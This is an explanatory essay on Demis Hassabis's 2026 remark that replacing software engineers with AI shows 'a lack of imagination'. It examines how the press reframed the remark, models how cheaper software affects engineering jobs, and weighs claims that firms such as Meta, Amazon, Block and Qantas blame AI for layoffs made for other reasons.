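# Demis Hassabis on AI and the layoffs at Meta and Amazon

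## What Hassabis said and how it was reported

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and ran it, later as Google DeepMind, until August 2026. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. In May 2026 he told the technology magazine WIRED that companies replacing software engineers with AI show "a lack of imagination". Large technology companies were cutting thousands of jobs at the time, and some of their executives had cited AI as a reason. News outlets soon presented the remark as his verdict on the layoffs at Amazon and Meta. The remark is part of a wider dispute about whether AI is causing such layoffs and whether companies should cut staff when they can do their work with fewer people.

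In August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would still lead Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to discover drugs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cited two people who said the handover had been under way for at least a year. So in May, Hassabis still held the chief executive's title but was already handing the daily running of Google's Gemini models to Kavukcuoglu.

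### The day of the interview

WIRED published the interview on Tuesday 19 May 2026, the day of Google I/O, the company's developer conference. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash there, and much of the pitch was about programming. In its announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, Google called the model its strongest yet for coding and for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It wrote that the model could help complete work that used to take a developer days "in a fraction of the time". The model could run on its own for hours, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn't just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026). Google also showed its coding product Antigravity 2.0, which had built a computer operating system for less than $1,000. According to Semafor, that job would once have taken teams of engineers months.

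A few hours after the event, Hassabis told Semafor that "coding is starting to work properly". His comments to WIRED about engineers' jobs did not mean that AI writes software badly. On the day the interview came out, his company was selling a tool for doing more of the engineers' work.

On the Wednesday, Meta began laying off about a tenth of its staff. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) had reported the company's confirmation of the plan in April, well before the interview appeared. Engineering and product teams were hit hardest, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, so anyone who criticised companies that week for replacing engineers was going to sound as if he meant Meta. Amazon and Meta were already familiar examples, since BBC's *Tech CEOs suddenly love blaming AI for mass job cuts. Why?* (2026) had included both in March among the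 companies whose executives attributed job cuts to AI.

### Four remarks and their targets

Later coverage drew mainly on four of Hassabis's remarks. He aimed two at people who make predictions about jobs and one at companies that replace engineers. In the last, he described what Google would like to do.

Hassabis told WIRED he had "no idea why people are going around talking with certainty about that". Accounts differ on what "that" meant. PC Gamer's *If engineers are becoming three or four times more productive* took it to mean the end of software development as a profession. CXM's *The AI Job Displacement Narrative Is Shifting. Employee Anxiety Isn't* took it to mean mass job loss among white-collar workers in general. On either account, he was objecting to forecasters' certainty, and someone who thinks most programming jobs will probably disappear could agree with that objection.

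In a second, sharper remark, Hassabis said there might be "an ulterior motive for putting those messages out – raising money or whatever". The messages are predictions of mass job loss, and CXM reported the remark as a comment on technology leaders. Hassabis named nobody in the quoted words. Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, published the same day, gives an idea of whom Google executives had in mind. In it, the journalist Casey Newton asked Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, about the forecasts of Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft, who expected AI to be able to automate all white-collar work within 18 months, and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who expected very high unemployment. Manyika offered to bet against anyone who predicted that half of all jobs would vanish in two years.

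Hassabis did not explain how a frightening forecast raises money, but presumably the more paid work a laboratory expects its systems to take over, the bigger the market it can promise investors. CXM noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. In the quoted remarks, Hassabis offered no evidence that anyone had slanted a forecast for this reason, and a forecast that helps its author raise money may still be right. Google had its own interests. It competes with the companies whose leaders made these predictions, and by August Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described it as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also sells coding tools to employers whose engineers have to be willing to use them.

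In his third remark, Hassabis criticized companies looking to replace engineers with AI, saying "it's a lack of imagination" and adding "a lack of understanding of what's really going to happen". The first charge is that managers cannot think of enough for their engineers to build. The second is that they have misjudged the future, which is slightly at odds with his complaint about other people's certainty, since he was claiming to know something about the future himself.

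Finally, Hassabis described an alternative to layoffs. If engineers were becoming "three or four times more productive", he said, then from DeepMind's and Google's point of view "we just [want to] do three or four times more stuff" (PC Gamer's brackets). The productivity figure was a supposition, and he gave no measurement to support it. He said what Google would like to do, but made no promise about hiring or avoiding layoffs. Someone else has been running DeepMind since August.

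Whether a company needs fewer engineers when AI makes them more productive depends on how much software it wants. If 100 engineers each become three times as productive, about 33 of them can write as much software as before, but writing three times as much still takes all 100. Hassabis wants to build more. "I have a million ideas, from lab drug discovery to game design", he said, and he would "love to have some free engineers" to work on them. He leads a drug-discovery company, and before DeepMind he worked at the games studio Lionhead and then founded another, Elixir, where he designed *Republic: The Revolution*. Jess Kinghorn, who wrote the PC Gamer piece, was not sure that doing more with the same resources could last, though she added that she is not a software engineer.

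### How the headlines changed the remarks

The earliest coverage was restrained. On the day of publication, Platformer paraphrased Hassabis as saying that replacing software developers with AI tools "may be a mistake". PC Gamer wrote in its headline that he reckons AI-induced job cuts "aren't inevitable", which is milder than his remark about imagination but keeps the subject general.

By 1 June, the Times of India had run a headline, preserved in Ground News' *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabis has a message for laid off engineers* (2026), that presented the remarks as a message to engineers at "Meta, Amazon, Block, and other companies". (Block is a payments company.) The quoted remarks name none of these three companies, and Hassabis does not address people who have lost their jobs in any of them. The headline also quoted his wish for "free engineers", which in that position reads almost like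 a job offer. In the fuller quotation, the phrase directly follows his thought about engineers becoming more productive, so he more likely meant Google engineers with time to spare because AI does some of their work.

Other outlets made the wording stronger. Tech Jack Solutions' *DeepMind's Hassabis Calls AI-Driven Layoffs "Dumb"* put "dumb" in quotation marks in its headline but said in its summary that the exact quotation was unconfirmed. The word does not appear in the remarks quoted by PC Gamer, Platformer and CXM. CXM reported that he called the wave of AI-related job cuts across the industry "misguided", quoting only that word. This is the closest that anything attributed to him comes to a judgement on layoffs that had actually happened. It is reasonable to infer that he disapproved of what Meta and Amazon were doing, but the reporters drew that inference, and it assumes that the two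 companies were in fact replacing engineers with AI.

The coverage obscured the remark about an ulterior motive more than any other. CXM reported it accurately, as a suspicion about people who predict mass unemployment. But a few paragraphs later it said that Hassabis was "not alone in this view" and cited two other chief executives, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, who had complained instead that companies blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons. A reader can easily conclude that Hassabis accused employers of using AI as an excuse, and that the "ulterior motive" was theirs. The detail about raising money fits a laboratory courting investors with a forecast much better than it fits a company explaining layoffs to its own staff.

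### Causes and strategy

People often confuse two claims about these layoffs. The first, about causes, is that AI is not the real reason for them. The second, about strategy, is that layoffs are a mistake even if AI makes them possible. Either can be true without the other. A company might truthfully report that AI now does the work of 50 engineers, dismiss all 50, and regret it when a competitor that kept its engineers releases better products. Another might wrongly blame AI for cuts that it needed to make because sales had collapsed.

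In the WIRED interview, Hassabis argued mainly about strategy. He started from the premise that AI may be making engineers several times more productive, which people who doubt AI's role in the layoffs tend to reject. Without a large productivity gain, companies would have no spare engineering time to use or, if they lacked imagination, to cut.

It was his colleague Manyika who argued about causes that same day. When Newton asked about chief executives who were cutting 5% of their workforce "to prepare for the AI future", Manyika replied that much more was going on than the effect of AI, and that "not much has happened yet", either in productivity or in jobs lost. Hassabis moved closer to this position in June, when, IBTimes UK's *Think AI Is Taking Your Job?* reported, he said that companies were copying one another's layoffs. Reading the June remark into the May interview could give the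 mistaken impression that Hassabis said AI had nothing to do with the layoffs.

### Four ways a layoff can be "because of AI"

The phrase "because of AI" is part of the trouble because it covers several quite different events. A layoff is an AI-attributed job cut if the employer names AI as a reason for it, whether or not AI was the cause. Such a cut may be any of four things, illustrated below with invented examples.

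- *Replacement*: the company cuts a job because AI already does its work. An insurer employs six people to write tests for its software. An AI agent has written nearly all the tests since spring, and the insurer dismisses four of the six.
- *Anticipatory cut*: the company cuts a job because its managers expect AI to do the work soon. A bank dismisses 50 of its 200 programmers in January, on the strength of what its directors have heard about the coding agents due that summer. Until then the other 150 have to cover the work.
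- *Budget cut to fund AI*: the company cuts a job to free money for AI spending, though AI does not do the work. A web-hosting firm closes its events team and spends the salaries on chips for a data centre. Nobody organises the events any more.
- *AI washing*: the company names AI as the reason for a layoff that has other causes. A retailer hired too many app developers during the pandemic, lets half of them go after a bad year, and tells shareholders that AI has made it leaner.

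If AI had made no progress in recent years, the insurer would still need its testers, the bank would have had no forecast to act on, and the hosting firm would have had no chips to buy. The retailer, however, would have made the same cuts. University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) defines AI washing as blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made regardless, and credits the term to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. By this test, layoffs made to fund AI are not AI washing, provided that the company is open about where the money is going, because spending on AI did cause them. The same announcement may also cover both a team whose work AI has taken over and a team that was simply expensive.

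Hassabis's criticism about a lack of imagination fits replacement well, because the company has spare engineers and cannot think what to do with them. His criticism about a lack of understanding fits anticipatory cuts, which depend entirely on a forecast. Neither applies well to AI washing, because a company shrinking after a bad year may have plenty of ideas but no money to pursue them.

Hassabis's words are hard to apply to Meta if it cut jobs to free up money for other spending. Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told staff in the April memo that the layoffs would help the company run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making". Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) described a second memo, sent two days before the layoffs, in which she also wrote that smaller teams would make Meta more productive. To the extent that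 the layoffs were meant to pay for other investments, Meta had decided that the money would do more good elsewhere, without claiming to have run out of work for its engineers. To show that this was a mistake, Hassabis would have to argue that the engineers were worth more to Meta than whatever it bought instead.

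## The case for doing more work with the same staff

The argument for keeping engineers depends on the projects that a company has turned down. A hypothetical firm has 100 engineers, each of whom costs $300,000 and completes one project a year. The firm runs the 100 projects that are worth at least $300,000 each and rejects the rest. If AI makes the engineers three times as productive, the lower of the two figures Hassabis supposed, a project costs $100,000, and any rejected project worth more than that becomes worth doing. If there are 200 of these, the firm has 300 projects and needs all 100 engineers. If there are 350, it should hire 50 more. If there are only 80, it needs 60 engineers and has no profitable work for the other 40.

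In these terms, Hassabis's complaint about imagination is that managers who can think of 80 projects would find 200 if they looked. This is plausible because nobody at this firm would have proposed a project worth $150,000 while every project cost $300,000, so a manager who relies on last year's list of rejected ideas will find too few. A company that does have more good ideas than engineers gains most by pursuing more of them, and it would lose that gain if it dismissed engineers just as each one became able to do three projects a year.

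An essay on the website AI as Normal Technology gives another reason not to dismiss people. Experienced staff have unwritten knowledge of the company and its systems that they need to use AI well, and they take it with them when they leave. The company also pays severance, damages morale and may have to rehire. The essay's argument is more against layoffs than for keeping the same number of engineers, because its alternative is to let people leave without replacing them, which shrinks the workforce almost as much within a few years.

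### Manyika on unmet demand

While Hassabis was talking about his own company's ideas, his colleague Manyika made a broader argument about the market in his conversation with Platformer. He said people would consume far more of some things, such as software, if someone could supply them: "We haven't built all the software we're going to build." Where demand is limited, he expected a quite different balance between jobs lost and jobs gained. He gave no example of limited demand, but bookkeeping might be one, since a company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap accountants become.

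There is an enormous amount of software that nobody has written yet, but jobs depend on how much of it people will pay for. A dentist might refuse to pay $60,000 for a custom booking app but gladly buy one for $20,000. At $5,000, the dentist would still want only one. Manyika's argument holds only if AI can lower prices enough to bring in a great many customers like this one who have not yet bought.

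He also argued that jobs are harder to automate than tasks. If two tasks depend on each other and AI speeds up only one, the pair moves at the speed of the slower. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example in which output depends on technology and human skill, and neither easily replaces the other. Doubling the efficiency of the technology raises output by only about a third, from 10 units to 13.3. The two seem even harder to swap in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one replaces the other, is 0.25, half the value in that example. So companies still need engineers, which supports Manyika's case. But the same bottleneck limits how much cheaper finished software gets, and his argument about demand depends on software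 getting cheaper.

### What cheaper software does to jobs

The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. This calculation assumes that e is constant, that engineers' pay is the only cost of making software, and that competition forces prices down along with costs. If engineers become A times as productive, the price falls to 1/A of its old level and customers buy A^e times as much. Since each engineer produces A times as much, the number of engineers needed changes by a factor of A^e divided by A, or A^(e − 1).

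If productivity triples, that factor is 0.58 when e is 0.5, exactly 1 when e is 1, and 1.73 when e is 1.5. With an elasticity of 1.5, a company with 100 engineers would end up with 173. Employment grows whenever the elasticity is above 1, and it grows more as the engineers become more productive.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that pay is the whole cost. Suppose pay is only half the cost of each unit of software, and the other half, which might cover computing, sales, legal work and customer support, does not change. Tripling productivity then cuts the engineers' share of each dollar of cost from 50 cents to about 17 cents, which brings the total to about 67 cents. The price falls by a third instead of two thirds.

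| Elasticity of demand | Engineers needed per 100 before, if pay is the whole cost | Engineers needed per 100 before, if pay is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 41 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 173 | 61 |
| 2.7 | about 650 | 100 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the same technology now removes 39 jobs in every 100, where before it added 73. This is because customers respond to the price, not to the engineers' productivity. The company has to sell three times as much software to keep everyone busy, whatever its other costs are, but a price cut of one third raises sales by only 84%. Keeping employment constant would take an elasticity of about 2.7.

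The elasticity needed to keep employment constant also rises as AI improves. Even if engineers' work became free, the price in this example could fall by at most half. With a tenfold gain in productivity, the elasticity would have to be nearly 3.9. A company whose other costs are large therefore has more reason to cut engineers as they become more productive, unless AI also lowers those other costs.

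People who are optimistic about jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies it to software, where lower costs can make it viable to build applications that nobody would have built before. But higher consumption of software does not guarantee more jobs for engineers. In the example above, customers buy 84% more software from 39% fewer engineers. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, job growth depends on demand responding strongly to price and on technology not being able to replace workers easily.

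These figures also assume that engineers' pay, customers' incomes and software quality stay the same, and that companies pass on all their savings to customers. A large change in demand for engineers would surely change their pay. If a company with few competitors keeps part of the saving as profit, its price falls less and it needs fewer engineers than the table shows. If software improves, people may buy more of it at the same price, and companies would then need more engineers than the table shows. The assumption of constant elasticity is perhaps the least realistic, since elasticity has changed enormously in other industries.

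### Textiles, steel and cars

The best historical evidence on this comes from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law. His *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) reports that output per worker in the American cotton industry rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century. Consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers even though each yard took far less labour. In steel and car making, too, productivity and employment grew together for many decades.

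Then employment fell. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 by 2011. Over the same period, the number of production workers in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes some of the losses to foreign trade, especially since the mid-1990s, but most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

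To explain the reversal, he ranks the uses of a product by how much they are worth to the buyer. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal, while curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. When cloth was expensive, most people could not afford most of its uses, so every price cut brought in many new purchases. By the middle of the twentieth century people had full closets, and a further price cut sold little more cloth. The invented firm's list of projects works the same way. A company that has rejected many ideas because they cost slightly too much will expand when costs fall, but it will eventually reach ideas that are hardly worth doing at any price.

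Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand at the beginning and end of each industry's history. It fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He calls these "very rough estimates", and they depend on an assumption about how the values of different uses are distributed. His model also assumes the favourable case in which pay is the only cost, so the price equals the wage divided by productivity. Still, the fall in all three industries is so large that its direction is hard to doubt.

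This history supports Hassabis and Manyika on software only if the industry is still in its early phase. Bessen limited his analysis of AI to the following ten or twenty years. After that, he thought, markets might become saturated, or AI might replace whole occupations, in which case strong demand for a product would no longer protect the workers who had made it. Automation has rarely replaced a whole occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found that only elevator operator had disappeared largely because of automation. Bessen also warns in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) that workers may have to make disruptive moves into new industries even where total employment holds up.

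### How elastic is demand for software?

Direct estimates for software are hard to find. The closest is a short report from March 2026, Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*. He measured productivity as American software output, adjusted for price changes, divided by the number of developers. Productivity grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Real output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers increased, reaching 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

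Bessen concludes that demand has been elastic for decades, but he does not estimate the elasticity. Dividing output growth by productivity growth gives a crude estimate of about 1.6 with the recent productivity figure and 2.4 with the earlier one. Neither estimate is reliable. The calculation counts all sales growth as a response to falling prices, which makes the result too high, because people also bought more software as their incomes rose and as they began banking and shopping on their phones. It also treats prices as having fallen as fast as productivity rose. If prices fell more slowly, customers were responding to smaller price cuts, and the true elasticity would be higher.

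He also points out that output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025 while jobs multiplied, so he finds it hard to see why a 50% gain from AI would reduce the number of jobs. His argument is reasonable for a gain of 50%, which is in the range he cites from case studies of AI. But the earlier gain took 22 years, which gave other sources of demand time to grow. Hassabis was supposing a gain of 200% or 300%. If that came within a few years, nearly all the new demand would have to come from falling prices.

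One recent study is less encouraging for the optimists. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were releasing somewhat more new apps on four major app marketplaces, but that total app use had not risen. If people were short of apps, one would expect them to use apps more when more became available. But app stores are probably a poor place to look for unmet demand, because their customers have only so many hours in the day. They also don't carry hospital scheduling systems or the software that runs warehouses, and a business might put up with bad software of that kind for years because better software costs too much. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* treats how demand will respond in the long run as an open empirical question that productivity gains alone cannot settle, which seems right.

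### One company and the whole market

Hassabis's advice can work for one company even if demand for software as a whole is not very elastic. Suppose a maker of accounting software cuts its price by a third while its rivals do not. It might triple its sales, mostly by taking their customers, and keep every engineer. But the rivals can buy the same coding tools and cut their prices too. The companies would then share a market that has grown only as much as total demand allows, so they could not all triple their sales.

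Competition still gives each of them a reason to keep its engineers, since a company that cuts staff to save money while its rivals improve their products may lose customers. This is probably the best argument for Hassabis's view as it applies to a company like Google. It doesn't show that jobs are safe across the industry, because the engineers one company keeps may put another company's engineers out of work.

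Google and Meta also differ from the accounting firm because they charge consumers nothing for most of their services, so they have no price to cut. More engineering has to earn back its cost through new products or through improvements that bring in more users or advertising. The first improvements to a feed or a search page may be worth a lot, but a company that ships three times as many will probably not earn three times as much. At some point, the next project is worth less than the salaries of the engineers who build it. Hassabis's "free engineers" still draw those salaries, and the company could spend the money on something else.

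Increasingly, that something else is computing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the price of AI coding tools at $100 to $250 per developer per month for moderate use and $500 to $2,000 for heavy use of agents. The top figure would add 8% to the cost of each engineer at the invented firm, where engineers cost $25,000 a month. If pay and AI fees together are the whole cost of software and the elasticity is 1.5, the firm grows from 100 engineers to 154 instead of 173. The difference is modest, but usage is climbing quickly. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), coding agents processed 41,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which AI suppliers usually charge) per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. The price of a given quality of AI fell over the same months, so bills may not have risen as much as usage.

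Computing power can directly limit the number of projects at a company that builds its own AI models. In an early 2026 Fortune interview, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, Hassabis explained why Google had merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. One reason was that even Google did not have enough computing power for two leading-edge projects. It had the researchers and presumably the ideas for both, so more productive engineers would not have removed that limit, although they might have used the chips more efficiently.

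Drug discovery, one of the two fields where Hassabis told WIRED he had ideas to pursue, has a similar problem. He told Fortune that a drug takes ten years on average to develop and costs billions of dollars, and that only about one in ten succeeds. Isomorphic Labs hopes to move most of the search for new drugs onto computers, but it must still test the results in laboratories and then in patients. Engineers' pay is a small part of the total cost, so tripling their productivity would not by itself make a drug much cheaper. Game design, his other example, fits his argument better because games don't need clinical trials.

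### The future Hassabis expects

In other interviews and essays, Hassabis has predicted far more disruption than his advice to employers might suggest. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, four months before the WIRED interview, he expected AI to begin affecting "the junior, entry-level side of jobs, internships" that year. He thought there was already some evidence of slower hiring and added, "we can feel that ourselves", quoted in the World Economic Forum's *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* (2026) took this to mean that he had noticed the effect at DeepMind. He advised students to become extremely good with AI tools, which he thought might serve them better than a traditional internship.

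This is hard to reconcile with having a million ideas and too few engineers. A company in that position ought to want more junior staff, particularly ones who are good with the new tools. His two statements are consistent if "the same staff" is taken literally. A company that lays nobody off, gives its staff AI and hires few beginners does three times as much work. That is better for its current engineers than for people looking for a first job, and his remarks to WIRED were about current engineers.

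Hassabis expects a complete transformation beyond the next few years. He told Fortune that, "done right", AI would bring a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years and then "a world of radical abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported this in the magazine under a headline with "a 10- or 15-year shakeout" coming first. The word "shakeout" is from the headline. In the published transcript, Hassabis gives 10 to 15 years as the wait for the golden era and does not describe working life in the meantime.

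At Stanford University, in the same week as the WIRED interview, he came closer to describing an upheaval. In the conversation, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he said AI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, unfolding over a decade instead of a century and causing "a lot of change and disruptions". He said the world would need a new kind of economic system if resources stopped being scarce. But for at least the next ten years, he expected young people who used AI well to be almost "super powered", perhaps working in small ventures more than in big companies, though he added, "I don't know."

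Hassabis did not say in WIRED whose ulterior motives he meant, but the Stanford conversation also helps identify them. In it, he complained that some of his "peers" were much too certain in their pronouncements, and soon afterwards suggested that some of the messages might be motivated by raising money. He was evidently talking about the leaders of other AI companies.

Hassabis and Manyika agree about the next few years but seem to disagree about the pace after that. Manyika told Platformer that AI researchers tend to overstate what will happen in labour markets, and that job loss was not what worried him for the next decade. Hassabis said at Stanford that economists' scepticism astounded him. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies for scenarios that run from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labour, and recommends a negative income tax, under which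 the state pays people whose earnings are low. The paper does not commit Hassabis to a forecast.

Hassabis's own timetable makes this argument harder to defend. In July 2026 he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, was probably only a few years away. At Stanford he had put it at about 2030, give or take a year. Such a system could presumably do an engineer's whole job, including the parts that now slow down the rest. More demand for software would then mean more demand for AI, and would no longer be a reason to keep engineers. Yet he expects people to be "super powered" until at least 2036. He could reply that companies will adopt AGI slowly, or that people will still want to choose the goals, but he did not explain at Stanford how the two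 predictions fit together.

In Bessen's history, textile employment grew for more than a century before demand was satisfied. If AI works ten times as fast, as Hassabis predicts, the equivalent period of job growth in software might last about a decade, and it may have begun already.

His advice to employers in 2026 is consistent with all of this, because it concerns the years in which AI still needs engineers to direct and check it. A company that dismissed its engineers in 2026 because it expected AGI in 2030 would go without them for about four years, when Hassabis thinks each engineer could get far more done than ever before.

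## The case that AI is an excuse for cuts made for other reasons

Hassabis's advice assumes that AI has given companies a choice between doing more work and employing fewer people. Many economists and executives doubt that most of the companies cutting staff had that choice. They think managers made the cuts for the usual reasons and then attributed them to AI.

### What the sceptics have said

In *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, published in February, Peter Cappelli (2026), who teaches management at the Wharton School, wrote that by 2025 it was hard to find cases where language models had taken over many jobs. The layoffs that companies had linked to AI looked increasingly unrelated to it, he wrote, or "at best, they were in anticipation that AI would replace workers". Earlier that month, the website Intelligibberish (2026) had quoted him saying more bluntly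 of the companies, "They're just hoping." He thought they named AI because they believed investors wanted to hear it. The same article quoted the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which saw no sign of firms replacing workers with AI "on a significant scale" and suspected them of "dressing up layoffs as good news rather than bad".

Cappelli also wrote that Sam Altman had said there was "AI washing" going on. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) reports a stronger claim, that Altman acknowledged that technology executives frequently use AI as cover. Both accounts are second-hand, and they leave it unclear how common Altman thought the practice was.

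In late May, a week after WIRED published its interview with Hassabis, Jensen Huang told the Singapore broadcaster CNA that many chief executives who connected AI to job losses were being "just too lazy". *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs* (Shibu, 2026) reports that he also said some of them wanted to "sound smart". His main argument, quoted by TechRadar, was that AI had become useful only six months earlier, so it could not have been the reason companies were laying people off two years ago.

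Huang's argument works against any company that claimed in 2024 that AI was already doing its employees' work, but not against one that was cutting jobs in anticipation of AI or to pay for chips. It is also weak against the Meta layoffs of May 2026, which fell within the six months when Huang himself said AI was useful.

Oxford Economics used a different test. If AI were replacing many workers, output per worker should be growing faster, but the firm found that it was growing more slowly. This is good evidence about the whole economy but can't show whether a particular employer told the truth. Shibu reports about 55,000 AI-attributed job cuts in the United States in 2025. Even if AI had done all of that work with no loss of output, output per worker would have risen by only about 0.03% in a country with roughly 160 million workers.

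Cappelli's doubts come partly from watching companies install AI. He told Fortune (2026) about a unit of Ricoh, a digital services company, that used language models to process insurance claims. A team of six, including three outside consultants, spent a year on the project. The unit's output was on course to triple, but its staff fell only from 44 to 39. Cappelli said the AI fees of about $200,000 a month exceeded the old payroll, while a Ricoh vice president said total costs had fallen by 15%. Such slow progress makes it hard to believe a company that announces it is replacing thousands of workers with AI without having done anything similar first. But the models have improved a good deal since the case study, so a company starting now might need less time.

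### Overhiring, debt and offshoring

The usual alternative explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Caleb Fenton, who blogs about software engineering, writes that from 2020 to 2022 these companies increased their staff by 30%, 40% or sometimes 100%, while interest rates were near zero. Rates then rose to about 5%.

Interest rates matter because most projects cost money now and earn it later. Suppose engineers who cost $900,000 could build something that would bring in $1 million in five years. With interest at zero, the company gains $100,000. At 5%, the future million is worth only about $784,000 today, so the project loses money. The company has fewer projects worth doing, although its engineers are as productive as before.

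Overhiring during the pandemic explains the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 well and those of 2026 less well. A firm might have grown from 100 people to 140 by 2022 and then found that it needed only 100. If a tenth of its staff left every year and it replaced none of them, it would be down to 92 by 2026 without laying anyone off. Anyone who blames the pandemic for a layoff in 2026 therefore has to explain why the company kept filling jobs it didn't need.

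Explaining the layoffs by more recent financial trouble avoids that difficulty. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) describes how the bank's analysts compared companies that had recently announced layoffs with others in the same industries. In 2025 the companies cutting staff had faster growth in capital expenditure, debt and interest costs, and slower growth in profits. The analysts suspected that these companies were really cutting staff to offset rising interest costs and falling profitability. But a company that borrows heavily to build data centres would also have faster growth in capital expenditure, debt and interest costs. Some of these layoffs may therefore have been budget cuts to fund AI rather than AI washing.

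Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, called AI a "convenient excuse" in an NPR interview published by WYSO as *Computer scientist on why he believes mass layoffs due to AI* (2026). He said that bold claims about AI had often come when a company's shares were doing badly or investors wanted lower costs. He and his colleague Arvind Narayanan had looked at "over half a dozen" examples. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examines layoffs among software engineers. Summarised Essays' *Why AI Hasn't Replaced Software Engineers* (2026) lists Block, Snap and Intuit among the companies the two accuse of AI washing.

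That is a small number, and the reasoning also has a problem. Companies rarely lay off thousands of people when everything is going well, so one would expect financial pressure behind most layoffs, including any that AI really made possible. Kapoor would need to show that companies naming AI were under more pressure than companies that made similar cuts without naming it.

In Australia, unions and experts say large companies are increasingly citing AI when they move work abroad, Jose and Chen (2026) reported in November in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*. The airline Qantas had announced that it would cut 850 jobs and outsource some corporate work overseas, as part of what it presented as an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) quotes the Australian Services Union accusing Qantas of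 "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Telstra, a telecommunications company, had cut jobs in its own AI venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India. If people in another country are doing the same work, AI has not replaced the people who used to do it.

### Why a manager might prefer to name AI

An executive who blames layoffs on overhiring admits a mistake, usually their own. One who blames weak sales tells investors that the company is in trouble. But an executive who cites AI looks farsighted and implies that the company will do as much work as before at lower cost. Outsiders can't easily check which explanation is true.

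Chief executives have personal reasons as well. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* cites a survey of 604 of them by the consulting firm BCG, in which half believed keeping their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. In a Harris Poll from early 2025, which Fortune cites, 74% thought they would lose their job within two years if they couldn't demonstrate success with AI. They also estimated that 35% of their companies' AI projects were mainly for show. A layoff is one of the quickest ways to make it look as if AI is producing results.

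The Work Forward suggests that some chief executives cite AI as the reason for layoffs to frighten the remaining staff into using it. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) also discusses the idea that companies use layoffs to make people adopt AI tools.

Some managers admit to a milder version of this. Summarised Essays mentions a survey in which 59% of hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining cuts. But a manager who emphasises the most flattering of several real reasons is exaggerating rather than inventing a reason. Hiring managers also don't usually write a large company's layoff announcements.

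By August 2026, some executives had begun to deny that AI was behind layoffs. Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) describes an Axios review that found leaders at Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft denying that AI had directly replaced workers, although they agreed that it was changing how people worked. Employers overall still named AI as a major cause of job cuts. If blaming AI now makes a company unpopular, some executives may be understating its role, and their denials deserve as much suspicion as earlier boasts that AI was replacing workers.

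### How investors respond

On average, investors have not been pleased when companies cite AI for job cuts, even if the companies hoped they would be. Block is an exception that people often mention. Its shares rose when it announced cuts of nearly 4,000 jobs and cited AI.

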